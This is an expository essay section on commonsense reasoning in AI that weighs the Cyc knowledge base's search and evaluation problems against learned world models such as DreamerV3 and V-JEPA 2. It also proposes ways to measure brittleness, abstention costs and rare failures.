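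Most of the paths are absurd. *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016) gives the example of asking Cyc what smaller events make up a birthday party. Cyc has a physics rule under which the excitation of a chemical substance is part of the process of absorbing light. Because the rule's conclusion is about one event being part of another, the engine starts to reason about photons to answer a question about a party. Cyc restricts what each term can apply to, which rules out giving birth to a prime number, but the restrictions don't help here because the relevant term accepts any kind of situation, including a birthday party. In another of the paper's examples, the engine uses a rule about cities and states to try to find out what is inside a leaf cell.

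Engineering cannot remove the problem entirely. Logic with as few as three variables is undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it, however long it runs. Sharma and Goolsbey (2019), in *Simulation-Based Approach to Efficient Commonsense Reasoning in Very Large Knowledge Bases*, count 29,716 rules in Cyc with more than five variables. An inference engine for such a language needs a cutoff at which it stops searching, even if it has not found an answer.

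### Cyc's remedies for slow search

Cycorp's specialised inference engines avoid much of this search. For instance, a module built to follow the classification of concepts can determine that dogs are animals without trying general rules. Cyc's designers separated what to write down from how to reason with it quickly, so that they could add a fast module without rewriting the knowledge.

Microtheories also reduce the search. If a question belongs to the microtheory of ordinary kitchens, the engine can skip assertions about vampires and the upper atmosphere. But something has to pick the right microtheory. Hamid Ekbia, another critic whom Provo quotes, welcomed Cyc's contexts but considered relevance their most serious problem, because somebody has to decide where each assertion belongs.

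A time limit prevents an endless search, and a user who gets no answer after five minutes at least knows that the system has failed. Time limits are less safe with default reasoning. Cyc weighs arguments for and against a conclusion, so if time runs out after it has found a general rule but before it has found the exception, it could apply the rule as if the exception were missing from the knowledge base.

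The remaining remedy is to try the promising paths first, and Cycorp's engineers have measured how well this works. For the 2016 experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 3,748 questions that Cycorp's staff had written for projects and for testing the system, and gave the engine five minutes for each. They left out questions that it could answer in a few milliseconds without chaining rules. The baseline was Cyc with the search methods its developers had accumulated over 31 years and were using daily in early 2015. It answered 64 per cent of the biology questions, 48 per cent of the military questions, and 26 per cent of the rest, which included the common-sense questions.

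They then added two kinds of guidance that a program learned from data. The first recorded the kinds of things for which each rule had worked. The rule about cities and states had succeeded with the University of Minnesota in Minneapolis and with Angel Stadium in Anaheim, so the program associated the rule with political and geographical places. When a question involved a leaf cell, it moved the rule to the back of the queue. The second predicted how many answers a sub-question would yield, based on 2.5 million examples from earlier searches. Sub-questions with a single condition had been answerable 94 per cent of the time, and those with two or more less than 1 per cent of the time.

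With both kinds of guidance, Cyc answered between 92 and 99 per cent of the questions in each group. The total time for the group that included common sense fell from 100.8 hours to 6.8 hours.

Sharma and Goolsbey next borrowed an idea from chess programs, which store endgames worked out backwards from the final position. They built a database of short sequences of rules that had led to at least one proof. In 2019 they had the engine run hundreds of thousands of simulated searches to learn which steps tended to succeed. This time they trained it on three-quarters of the questions and tested it on the remaining quarter, rotating which quarter they held back, with a limit of ten minutes per question.

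| Year | Questions | Baseline answered | Answered with new guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 307 on military matters | 48% | 99% |
| 2016 | 1,705 on biology | 64% | 96% |
| 2016 | 1,736 others, including common sense | 26% | 92% |
| 2017 | 600 that took the baseline up to half a minute | 97% | 98% |
| 2017 | 309 that took it half a minute to 10 minutes | 60% | 91% |
| 2017 | 225 that took it 10 to 40 minutes | 23% | 80% |
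| 2017 | 277 that took it 40 to 60 minutes, in two groups | 8% and 20% | 97% in both |
| 2019 | 1,022 in four groups | 46% to 82% | 92% to 94% |

The engineers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the low baseline figures do not measure Cyc's success rate on ordinary ones. But the figures isolate the effect of search unusually well, because the new guidance in 2016 changed only the order in which the engine tried things. The share of questions answered in the last group rose from 26 to 92 per cent. Cyc therefore already had the knowledge to answer about two-thirds of that group, but the engine had failed to reach it within five minutes.

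The later baselines included the earlier improvements, but the 2019 baseline still left 18 to 54 per cent of the questions in each group unanswered after ten minutes. The questions were different from those of 2016, so the figures don't show whether search had become harder overall. By 2019 the knowledge base had grown from 21.7 million assertions to 27.3 million. More knowledge gives Cyc more to fall back on, but it also gives the engine more paths to try, and these effects work against each other unless the search guidance keeps improving.

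These experiments are weak evidence of how Cyc would handle unforeseen problems. Cycorp's staff wrote the questions, and they knew what was in Cyc and how to phrase a question in its language. The figures count the answers Cyc derived, which are only as true as the assertions behind them. More importantly, the program learned from past successes to prefer rules in situations where they had worked before. In an unfamiliar situation, the useful rule may come from a distant subject and never have been needed before. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected such distant knowledge to keep a program from failing at the edge of its expertise. The guided engine would still reach that rule eventually, but perhaps not within ten minutes.

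### Know-how that is not made of statements

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought the problem began before anyone wrote an assertion, because what we rely on in everyday life is mostly "skills for dealing with things and people rather than facts about them" (quoted by Provo). We acquire these skills through practice and can't recover them afterwards as facts and rules. Someone opening a stiff door, for example, adjusts their grip and leans in a little, but would struggle to say how much.

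If he was right, asking people what they know will miss the part that matters most. The sociologist Harry Collins saw something like this at the University of Bath when he watched a builder of expert systems interview a crystal grower. They talked mostly about what was in the textbooks and much less about the grower's practical experience. Lenat's team also began with written material, but they were looking for what it left out.

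In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, his 1991 response to Lenat and Feigenbaum, the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a statement's meaning can't be separated from the conversations and purposes for which people use it. "The road is clear" means one thing to a driver about to overtake and another to someone planning a parade. A formal assertion contains only what its writer chose to include. As a more modest use for Cyc, Smith suggested keeping the original English articles, with all their connotations, and using the formal structures to index them.

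Forsythe objected on anthropological grounds that common sense is cultural and therefore local, so universal common sense is a contradiction in terms. Adam likewise argued that Cyc's "we" meant its builders and people like them.

Smith was criticising a version of Cyc that had no microtheories, and microtheories answer part of his complaint. Cyc can now give "the road is clear" different consequences in two contexts, and it can hold the beliefs of two cultures without contradiction. But Adam pointed out that Cyc's builders still decide which views get their own context. She doubted, for example, that a feminist economics that counts women's unpaid work would get one alongside capitalism and Marxism.

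A defender of Cyc can also accept much of what Dreyfus wrote about people. Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted Cyc to understand people who see and move, without seeing or moving itself. A program can work out that a locked door will delay an ambulance without having the skill of opening doors, and it can reject a job start date earlier than the applicant's birth without ever having been employed. Smith himself urged researchers to accept that their systems represent the world differently from people. It is still unclear how many of the situations in which programs fail call only for this kind of reasoning, and how many call for a physical skill such as opening a stiff door.

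### Which of the objections are empirical

The objection about search can be tested, and Cycorp's measurements support it for hard questions. Anyone with the full system could extend the test by taking questions from outsiders and giving the engine an hour, then a day, to answer the ones it fails at first.

Evidence can also settle the objections about missing facts and badly fitting symbols, as long as critics frame them as claims about rates. A single missing fact proves little, because someone can quickly add it. It is more informative to measure how often new questions expose new gaps as the knowledge base grows. For symbols, testers could collect descriptions of situations in people's own words and count how often a program picks the right formal version.

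The claim that common sense is not made of statements is partly philosophical, and no experiment will decide what knowledge is. But it implies that a program will keep failing on some everyday problems however many true statements it has and however quickly it finds them. This is difficult to test because such failures look just like failures of the other kinds. Guha and Lenat wrote in 1990 that Cyc's failure might indicate whether the symbolic approach was flawed. Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, replied that the project might simply fail because the task was too difficult, which would reveal little about its assumptions. Before blaming a failure on the nature of common sense, a critic would have to show that Cyc contained the relevant facts, in terms that fitted the situation, and that its engine had found them.

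## The case for learned world models

Many of the complaints about Cyc arise because people have to write its knowledge. The main alternative is a learned world model, a program trained on recordings of the world to predict how a situation will develop, often given an action. The best-known advocate of this approach is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and later left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs.

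LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes common sense as a collection of world models that indicate "what is likely, what is plausible, and what is impossible". People and animals that have such models can predict the results of actions they have never tried, and so avoid dangerous mistakes in unknown situations. A system that plans with a world model chooses actions by comparing their predicted outcomes, so it always makes the kind of prediction that MYCIN left out. However, it would still have to learn that cholera drains the body of fluid.

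### From observation to action

Take a robot with a camera. Planning with a world model goes as follows.

1. An encoder compresses the latest observation, xₜ, into an internal state, sₜ. This is a list of numbers that should keep what matters for prediction, such as the position of a cup, and drop details like the grain of the table.
2. The model takes this state and a possible action, aₜ, and predicts the next state: ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). The hat marks a prediction.
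3. The system feeds the predicted state back into the model with a second action, then a third, up to H steps ahead. It does this for many different sequences of actions.
4. It picks the sequence with the highest expected reward:

 a\* = argmax E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ... + γᴴ⁻¹rH ]

Here r₁ is the predicted reward at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on. E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The robot carries out the first action, makes a new observation and repeats the process.

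Engineers have planned this way since the 1950s, using a method called model-predictive control, but they usually wrote the equations for f themselves. In a learned world model, f is learned from data.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery. Suppose that arriving on time is worth 10, arriving late is worth 8, and a skid costs 500. The driver puts the chance of a skid at 10 per cent at normal speed and 0.1 per cent at low speed. The expected rewards are then

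normal speed: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −41

low speed: 0.999 × 8 − 0.001 × 500 ≈ 7.5

The driver slows down without needing a rule about snow. But if the driver had learned only from dry roads and put the risk at 0.1 per cent at either speed, normal speed would score highest, at about 9.5. The driver would then keep to normal speed and skid, even though the planning was just as sound.

### What a model can learn by watching

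LeCun expects a model to learn about things like snow mainly by observation. To predict a video well, a model must learn that the world is three-dimensional, that objects move independently, and that they don't vanish when something passes in front of them. Nobody has to notice these facts or put them into words. The model can also approach Gunning's question about the elephant and the doorway more naturally, because it can work from how the scene looks instead of a list of measurements.

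In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received some 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves. A typical large language model is trained on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. The comparison overstates how much information vision provides, since most of the visual bytes repeat what came before. Even so, it suggests that visual data might give a program the knowledge that people seldom write down.

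Most of what a video contains is unpredictable, however, such as how every leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore predicts the internal state that the encoder will produce from the next part of the video, rather than the pixels. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position of every molecule. Training has to prevent the encoder from producing the same output for everything, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

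### DreamerV3

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents the third version of Dreamer, a system of three neural networks that learn together. The world model predicts the next state and its reward, the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and the actor chooses actions. The actor learns entirely from 16-step sequences that the world model predicts, with the critic estimating the reward after those steps.

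Hafner and colleagues ran Dreamer on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes, without changing its settings. It matched or beat most of the specialised methods they compared it with. On a set of 30 maze-like tasks, it outscored two other methods that used ten times as much data.

It also learned to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human examples. A player has to obtain a series of 12 items, each needed for later ones, in a new randomly generated world each game. This takes experienced people about 20 minutes. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, each using one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier system that learned partly from recordings of human players had needed 720 processors for the same time. The researchers simplified the game somewhat by speeding up the breaking of blocks and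 providing ready-made crafting actions. But *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which describes a variant of the system, notes that DreamerV3 solves the diamond task only occasionally.

These results are not evidence that Dreamer can cope with unforeseen situations. Hafner and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean that older learning methods needed experts to readjust them for each new kind of task. Dreamer largely removes that work, but it still has to train on each task, and they leave a single world model for many domains to future research. Dreamer also simulates possible futures only during training. When it plays, the actor picks each move "without lookahead", so in a situation that training had not covered, it would rely on the behavior it had already learned.

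One of their experiments supports LeCun's argument more directly. On 14 tasks, they blocked different training signals to see which ones the system relied on. Its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, a signal that isn't specific to any task, and much less on learning to predict rewards.

### V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop at Meta, plans as it acts. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the internal representation of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements, using less than 62 hours of video with no labels for what the arm was trying to do or whether it succeeded.

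To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The system looks for actions that minimise

‖ẑ − z_goal‖₁

where ẑ is the predicted representation after those actions, z_goal is the representation of the picture, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. A small distance does the job of a high reward. In the robot tests, the system sampled 800 possible actions, moved its sampling towards the best of them, and repeated this ten times before acting. Each action took 16 seconds to choose.

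Assran and colleagues tested the world model in two laboratories absent from its training data, without collecting any new data there. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to map images directly to actions by imitating demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
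| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

This is a better test of unfamiliar conditions than anything in the Dreamer paper, though the setting, cups and boxes on a table in a new room, was only mildly novel. It doesn't prove that planning made the difference, because the two systems also learned from different data. Octo was trained on over a million robot demonstrations, while V-JEPA 2 was trained on far more ordinary video. People also helped by supplying two intermediate pictures for the pick-and-place tasks and by trying several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

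### The systems of 2026

*Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey, divides world models into renderers, simulators and planners. Some of the most visible new systems generate scenes that people can watch or explore. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) produces up to a minute of high-resolution video from one or more images, and the company reports that it keeps improving with more computing power. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's latest simulator, which responds to its user in real time. LeCun says in his lecture that world models should not be simulators or video generators, since a planner needs to predict the consequences of an action and has little use for a convincing picture of them. Assran and colleagues' work on V-JEPA 2 offers some support for this view. They also planned with Cosmos, a video generator, which took four minutes per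 action and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object.

*T2-z* (2026) deals with the harder problem of conditions a camera can't show, such as how heavy or slippery something is. It adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a robot's world model to represent these conditions. When the robot enters a new environment, it tries one or more actions, and T2-z adjusts only those numbers until the model's predictions fit what happened. Across seven simulated settings and four real tasks, this raised the success rate from 34 to 73 per cent. With Cyc, something has to pick the right microtheory, whereas T2-z infers the conditions from its prediction errors. However, it needs at least one trial to learn from, so it doesn't help when the first mistake is fatal.

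In *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), a robot trained in simulation to fit a wrench to one size of nut succeeded in 74 per cent of real attempts with that size. With two sizes it had not trained on, it succeeded in 80 and 33 per cent of attempts, but there were only 15 attempts for each.

### Why performance might fall gradually

Unlike a formal symbol, an internal state can be a little different from another. If the encoder gives similar situations similar states, and the model is smooth, its predictions will change gradually as conditions become less familiar. In mathematical terms, there is a number L such that

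‖f(s′, a) − f(s, a)‖ ≤ L × ‖s′ − s‖

If L is 2 and a new scene is 0.05 away from a familiar one, the predictions for the two scenes differ by at most 0.1. A robot that has handled many cups should therefore do something reasonable with an oddly shaped mug, even if it has no category for such mugs.

However, situations that look alike can behave differently. Black ice resembles a wet road, so an encoder trained on ordinary driving may give them nearly the same state. A smooth model will then predict nearly the same stopping distance for both, with no sign of the error in its output. Smoothness therefore doesn't guarantee graceful degradation, because the errors can jump even when the predictions change gradually.

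With more data, the encoder could learn to tell the two apart without anyone having to identify the gap first, as someone would with Cyc. But the gains can be small. When Assran and colleagues increased their training set from 2 million to 22 million videos, average accuracy on six visual recognition tests rose by one percentage point. Those tests use ordinary scenes, so they don't measure whether the extra video helped with rare ones. An event that happens once in a million hours would appear about once in V-JEPA 2's training set.

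A system could also detect that a situation is unfamiliar, even if it can't predict what will happen. One way is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points. Where the data are plentiful they should all learn much the same thing, and elsewhere they have no reason to agree. Suppose five models predict a car's stopping distance in metres:

| Road | Five predictions | Average | Standard deviation |
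|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 39, 40, 40, 40, 41 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Icy | 35, 48, 60, 72, 90 | 61 | 19 |

The average prediction for the icy road is of little use, but the wide spread between predictions is a warning. The system could slow down, hand over to a person or decline to act (abstention) whenever the standard deviation passes some limit. The warning fails if all five models make the same error, as they may on black ice if they learned from the same dry and wet roads.

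LeCun describes a related signal that needs only one model. A network can be trained to assign low "energy" to inputs like its training data and higher energy to everything else. He also thinks future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are. When a prediction is uncertain, he says, the system should take the action, see what happens and correct the model, much as babies drop toys from a highchair to check that they fall. Experimenting this way would be dangerous on black ice, and in such settings a system would have to treat the same uncertainty as a reason to stop. In V-JEPA 2, the planning procedure returns the best action it has found, even if that action is poor.

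### Whether language models are world models

LeCun's case rests partly on the limits of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, which he considers a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He argues that text leaves out most of what people learn from the physical world, and that a pure language model produces its answer word by word without searching for actions that would achieve a goal. He also expects these models to be brittle. Developers can train a model on common questions, but there will always be many rarer ones, and a system that seemed brilliant will suddenly miss something basic.

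Others think that predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever the text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this by training a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that its internal activity contained a record of the board, and that when they altered the record, the moves it predicted changed to match. The experiment shows that a program can acquire a model of a situation from sequences of symbols alone, although an Othello board is far simpler than a kitchen.

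Some of the disagreement is about the system around the language model. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, suggested to LeCun that language models can generate many candidate answers for another program to score, and that this is a form of search. LeCun agreed, but called it very primitive. Under his definition, a world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. A language model that reads "the glass is on the edge of the table and the cat pushes it" and continues with broken glass has done that, at least in words, but this doesn't show that it can predict where the pieces will land. In his lecture, LeCun acknowledges that AI can already write code, pass the bar exam and win the mathematical olympiad, and contrasts this with its inability to clear a dinner table. The two approaches are also beginning to merge. *LaLa-World* (2026) describes a world model for robots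 in which actions are given as ordinary English sentences.

### Errors that grow with every step

A planner that looks 20 steps ahead feeds the model its own predictions 19 times. Each prediction is slightly wrong, and the next one starts from the wrong place. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the difference between two completely different states, and each step also multiplies the existing error by 1.2. Then

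eₙ₊₁ = 1.2 × eₙ + 0.01

and, starting from no error, after n steps

eₙ = 0.01 × (1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2

| Steps ahead | Error if errors only add up | Error if they also grow by 1.2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.87 |

After 20 steps the second prediction is useless. The factor of 1.2 is only an illustration, and in some situations errors shrink. A ball rolling in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and if each step multiplied the error by 0.8, the total error would never exceed 0.05. In unfamiliar conditions, though, there is reason to expect errors to grow, because a slightly wrong state may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse. The planner can add to the problem because it searches for the sequence with the best predicted outcome, and some sequences will look good only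 because the model is wrong about them.

The usual reply is that a system doesn't have to carry out the whole plan. V-JEPA 2 performs one action and plans again from a new image. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) describes a system for robot hands and grippers that replans after executing the first part of each plan. Every new observation replaces the predicted state with a measured one, which brings the accumulated error back to nearly zero, so even a poor model can be good enough. In one of V-JEPA 2's reaching tests, the movement the model rated highest was in the right direction but only about half as long as needed. If the robot covers half of the remaining distance each time, three actions take it seven-eighths of the way.

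Replanning does not make distant predictions more accurate, and some tasks depend on them. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested planners that looked five steps ahead, with targets either five or twenty steps away. The predictions gave useful guidance only for targets near the end of the predicted sequence. Looking further ahead also leads to the same exponential growth in possibilities that slows down Cyc, since ten possible actions at each of n steps make 10ⁿ possible plans.

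LeCun's longer-term solution is a hierarchy of models. A high-level model would plan a trip to Paris in a few large steps, such as getting to the airport and catching a plane, and lower-level models would work out the details of each step. If four large steps replaced twenty small ones, with the same error and growth per step, the final error would be about 0.05 instead of 1.87. But in his 2022 paper he called the module meant to find the intermediate goals the "most mysterious" part of his proposal, and in the V-JEPA 2 experiments people supplied those goals as pictures.

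Neither remedy helps much when an early action can't be undone. By the time a new observation shows that the car is skidding, it is too late to enter the bend more slowly.

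## Where the views part, and how each point could be tested

Lenat and LeCun both think programs fail in unforeseen situations because they lack common sense, but they disagree about how programs should get it. No single experiment could settle this dispute, since hand-written knowledge might help with medical records but not help a robot. However, evidence could answer each of the five narrower questions behind the dispute.

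| Question | Why people disagree | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does broad knowledge help more as cases become less familiar? | Lenat and Feigenbaum expected it to cushion a program's fall at the edge of its expertise; Gunning thought formal symbols fit real situations badly | Failures with and without the knowledge, on familiar and unfamiliar cases |
| Does it reduce failures in real use? | Cycorp has paying customers, but they are only indirect evidence | Failures in working systems that have the knowledge and in similar ones that don't |
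| Does it add anything to a trained model? | LeCun expects models to learn common sense by observation; Chaudhri and colleagues think AI still needs knowledge that people have checked | Failures of the same model with and without the knowledge |
| Do trained models degrade gradually unaided? | Similar scenes produce similar predictions, but black ice can look like a wet road | Failures at several degrees of unfamiliarity |
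| What happens when errors are rare and costly? | A system can do very well on average and still fail in the one case that kills somebody | The cost of errors and abstentions, over enough trials to catch rare failures |

Lenat asked how far a user would get with something simpler than Cyc. Thirty years later, Chaudhri and colleagues write that AI researchers have not conclusively settled the question. Researchers have made great progress with simpler tools, many of them neural networks, on machine translation, grammar correction and speech understanding, which were among the original uses for Cyc. But most of what people translate or dictate is fairly ordinary, so this progress is mainly evidence of how well simpler tools handle familiar cases.

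### Failures with and without the knowledge

Suppose a program fails on 5 per cent of familiar cases and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Its builders then connect it to a broad knowledge base and run it again.

| Cases | Failures without the knowledge | Failures with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Unfamiliar | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

The benefit specific to unfamiliar cases is the difference between the two reductions:

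(60 − 45) − (5 − 5) = 15 percentage points

If another program's failures fell by 15 points on familiar cases as well as unfamiliar ones, the specific benefit would be zero. The knowledge would still be worth having, but it would not help more as cases became less familiar, as the Breadth Hypothesis predicts it should.

The result can also depend on whether the reduction in failures is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. Suppose failures on familiar cases had fallen from 5 to 3.75 per cent. The knowledge would then have removed a quarter of the failures in both rows, yet the specific benefit would still be 13.75 percentage points. Anyone publishing such a comparison should give all four failure rates.

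An ablation removes one component of a system and measures how the results change. Everything else has to stay the same, which is difficult with Cyc because a smaller knowledge base is also quicker to search. If the full version does worse under a five-minute limit, the cause may be slow search rather than faulty knowledge, so testers would need a second run with much more time. They would also need a version whose builders had spent the same effort on extra specialist rules, because the 15 points might otherwise be due only to the additional work.

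The unfamiliar cases should come from people who built neither the program nor the knowledge base. Jarrold (2003), in *Using an Ontology to Evaluate a Large Rule Based Ontology*, described a similar test for Cyc, whose internal testing system he had created while working at Cycorp. Engineers would spend a week improving Cyc's answers to one set of questions, and then Cyc would be tested on a second set the engineers had not seen. He gave no results from such a trial. The closest test to a comparison of performance with and without Cyc used chemistry questions.

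Chaudhri and colleagues suggest using formal knowledge to find unusual cases and building a compact test from them. This would save work, but if the knowledge came from Cyc, the test would favour cases that Cyc's builders had already thought of. A test can also fail to measure what its designers intended. The Winograd schema challenge consists of puzzles like Lenat's two sentences about the police and the demonstrators. Its designers expected programs to need common sense to solve them, but researchers have since built programs that do well without explicit common sense.

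With 100 unfamiliar cases for each version of the program, chance alone would make the 15-point reduction uncertain by about 14 points either way, compared with about 4 points with 1,000 cases for each.

Testing for graceful degradation requires cases at more than two levels of unfamiliarity. Suppose that, at four increasing levels, one model fails on 5, 20, 40 and 60 per cent of cases and another fails on 5, 5, 5 and 60 per cent. A test of only the first and last levels would not distinguish the first model's gradual decline from the second's sudden one.

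### Wrong answers and abstentions

Failure rates leave out the difference between a fatal prescription and an honest "I don't know". One way to include it is to give each outcome a cost:

cost per case = share wrong × cost of an error + share abstained × cost of abstaining

In another made-up example, an error costs 100 and an abstention costs 5, perhaps because a person has to take over.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Cost per case |
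|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.10 × 100 = 10 |
| Sometimes abstains | 80% | 1% | 19% | 0.01 × 100 + 0.19 × 5 = 1.95 |

The first system would score higher on an ordinary accuracy test, although its total penalty is about five times the cautious system's. The cautious system keeps the lower total until the penalty for an abstention reaches about 47, nearly half the penalty for an error. Abstentions could be that harmful on a motorway, where a car that stops because it is unsure creates a danger of its own.

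The same penalties determine when a system should answer. If it has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is (1 − p) × 100, which is less than 5 only when p is above 0.95.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such a threshold, t, in the instructions for each test question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than t. At t = 0.95 the penalty is 19 points, which matches the trade-off in the example, where a right answer saves 5 compared with abstaining and a wrong one loses 95, or 19 times as much.

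Most tests of language models don't work this way. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave at most partial credit. With no credit for abstaining and no penalty for errors, guessing can only raise a score, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train their models to guess. Comparing Cyc with language models on such tests would also be unfair to Cyc, which often gives no answer when it can't find a proof.

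A threshold is useful only if the system's confidence is reliable. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Testers would have to check a model's confidence the same way, with a separate check for unfamiliar cases, where it could be far too high even if it is reliable on familiar ones. They would also have to check the marking because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, an answer may be valid even if it isn't on the list of accepted answers.

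### Failures too rare to see

If errors have very serious consequences, even a low failure rate may be unacceptable, and a test may be too short to reveal it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* was a reminder to surgeons who claimed that their operations carried no risk of death because nobody in their series had died.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

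(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The true rate is therefore no higher than about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Drug researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 15% |
| 300 | 1% |
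| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

V-JEPA 2 reached the target position in all 20 trials, but with so few trials, its true failure rate could still be about one in seven. That estimate assumes the trials were independent, and ten attempts in the same laboratory have a lot in common.

Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. A system ten times better than this target would still have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in those trials. After one failure, testers would need about 47,000 trials in total.

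The trials must also include the dangerous conditions. If one drive in a thousand meets black ice, 30,000 ordinary drives will include about 30 on ice. Even if all 30 go well, the failure rate on ice could be as high as 10 per cent. Testers can seek out icy roads only if they know that ice is a danger, and brittleness concerns dangers that nobody foresaw.

The bound is a pessimistic limit, so the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that using the bound to compare options can mix incompatible methods. A system with no failures in 300 trials gets a limit of 1 per cent, while one with ten failures in 3,000 trials gets an estimate of 0.33 per cent. The lower figure doesn't show that the second system is safer, because only the first figure is a pessimistic limit.

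### Davis's proposal for evaluating Cyc

These measures would apply to any system, but Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common-sense reasoning, considered how to evaluate Cyc in particular. In *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) reported that AI researchers generally regarded the project as "a very elaborate failure", although few people outside the project had ever used Cyc. He wanted to find out whether they were neglecting something valuable. He was not interested in grading Cyc or ranking it against a rival, since he thought no other system was really competing with it.

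Cyc is hard to test partly because it has no specific task to be judged on, as Google Translate has translation. Outsiders don't know which problems would test it fairly. Newcomers also find the system hard to use and even harder to inspect, so any evaluation would depend on Cycorp's cooperation.

The easiest measurement is also the least useful. Testers often check a knowledge base for precision, the share of its assertions that are true. For NELL, the system that collected statements from the web, they could download a few hundred assertions and check them. Davis presumed that Cyc would score close to 100 per cent because people had written its assertions by hand. But a knowledge base that contained only "dogs are animals" would score 100 per cent too. What matters more for Cyc is coverage, or recall:

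coverage = common-sense facts in Cyc / all common-sense facts

Nobody knows the bottom number, or even how to draw up a representative sample of common sense.

True assertions can also combine into false conclusions. In 2000 Jarrold had Cyc spend eight and a half hours deriving whatever it could about 634 relations. One of its 6,229 conclusions was "Vienna is wet". Cyc had derived this from the assertions that the Danube is a liquid, that the Danube touches Vienna, and that an object is wet if a liquid touches it. The engineers changed the last rule to say that the object is at least partially wet. From an informal check, Jarrold estimated the ratio of nonsensical to sensible conclusions at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, and he acknowledged that the exercise lacked rigour. That range is too wide to be very informative, but the exercise shows why testers should check Cyc's conclusions as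 well as the assertions people have entered.

Davis asked Cycorp to publish three things:

- An overview of what Cyc contained, what people could easily add, which common-sense problems seemed too difficult, and how the company tested the system. He also asked whether covering the original 400 encyclopedia articles was still a goal.
- A substantial collection of examples that Cyc could handle, with variants to help explain why irrelevant rules didn't lead it astray. He called the number published so far "astonishingly small".
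- A detailed account of at least one subject that Cyc handled well, including its basic concepts, facts and sample inferences.

He also hoped for a task on which Cyc visibly excelled, and suggested having it reject impossible translations. That would come close to a with-and-without comparison, because testers could count a translation program's absurd errors before and after Cyc filtered them.

Outside experts would then test coverage. For each inference, they would check whether Cyc had the necessary knowledge. If it did but still failed, they would determine whether its reasoning methods were too weak, the search took too long, or Cyc favored a wrong answer. If the knowledge was missing, they would estimate how much work an experienced Cyc engineer and an outsider would each need to add it without making other answers worse. The experts would also study one or more subject areas closely,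 and talented non-experts would try to learn the system.

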